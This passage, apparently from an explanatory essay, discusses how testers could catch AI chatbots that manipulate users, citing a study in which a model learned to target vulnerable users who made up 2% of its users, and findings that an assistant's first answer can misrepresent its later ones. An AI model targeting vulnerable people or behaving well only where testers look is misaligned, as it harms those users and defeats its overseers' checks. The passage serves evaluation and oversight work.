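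Testers would need to include vulnerable users deliberately. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target vulnerable users who made up only 2% of all users. A random sample of 100 users from that population would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98^100). Scripted users who seem lonely, frightened or in debt would reveal the problem much sooner.

The tests would also need to cover whole conversations. Liscio and colleagues found that an assistant's first answer could be a misleading guide to its later ones, and that a method that worked for one value could fail for its opposite. A tester who tried only independent-minded users might therefore approve an assistant that treats cautious users badly.

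This kind of testing is expensive, and testers would have to repeat it whenever a company updated its model. They also can't test chatbots or campaigns they don't know about. But testing is one of the few safeguards that could catch manipulation by a system that keeps no profile, because testers check what the system tells users rather than what the company stores.
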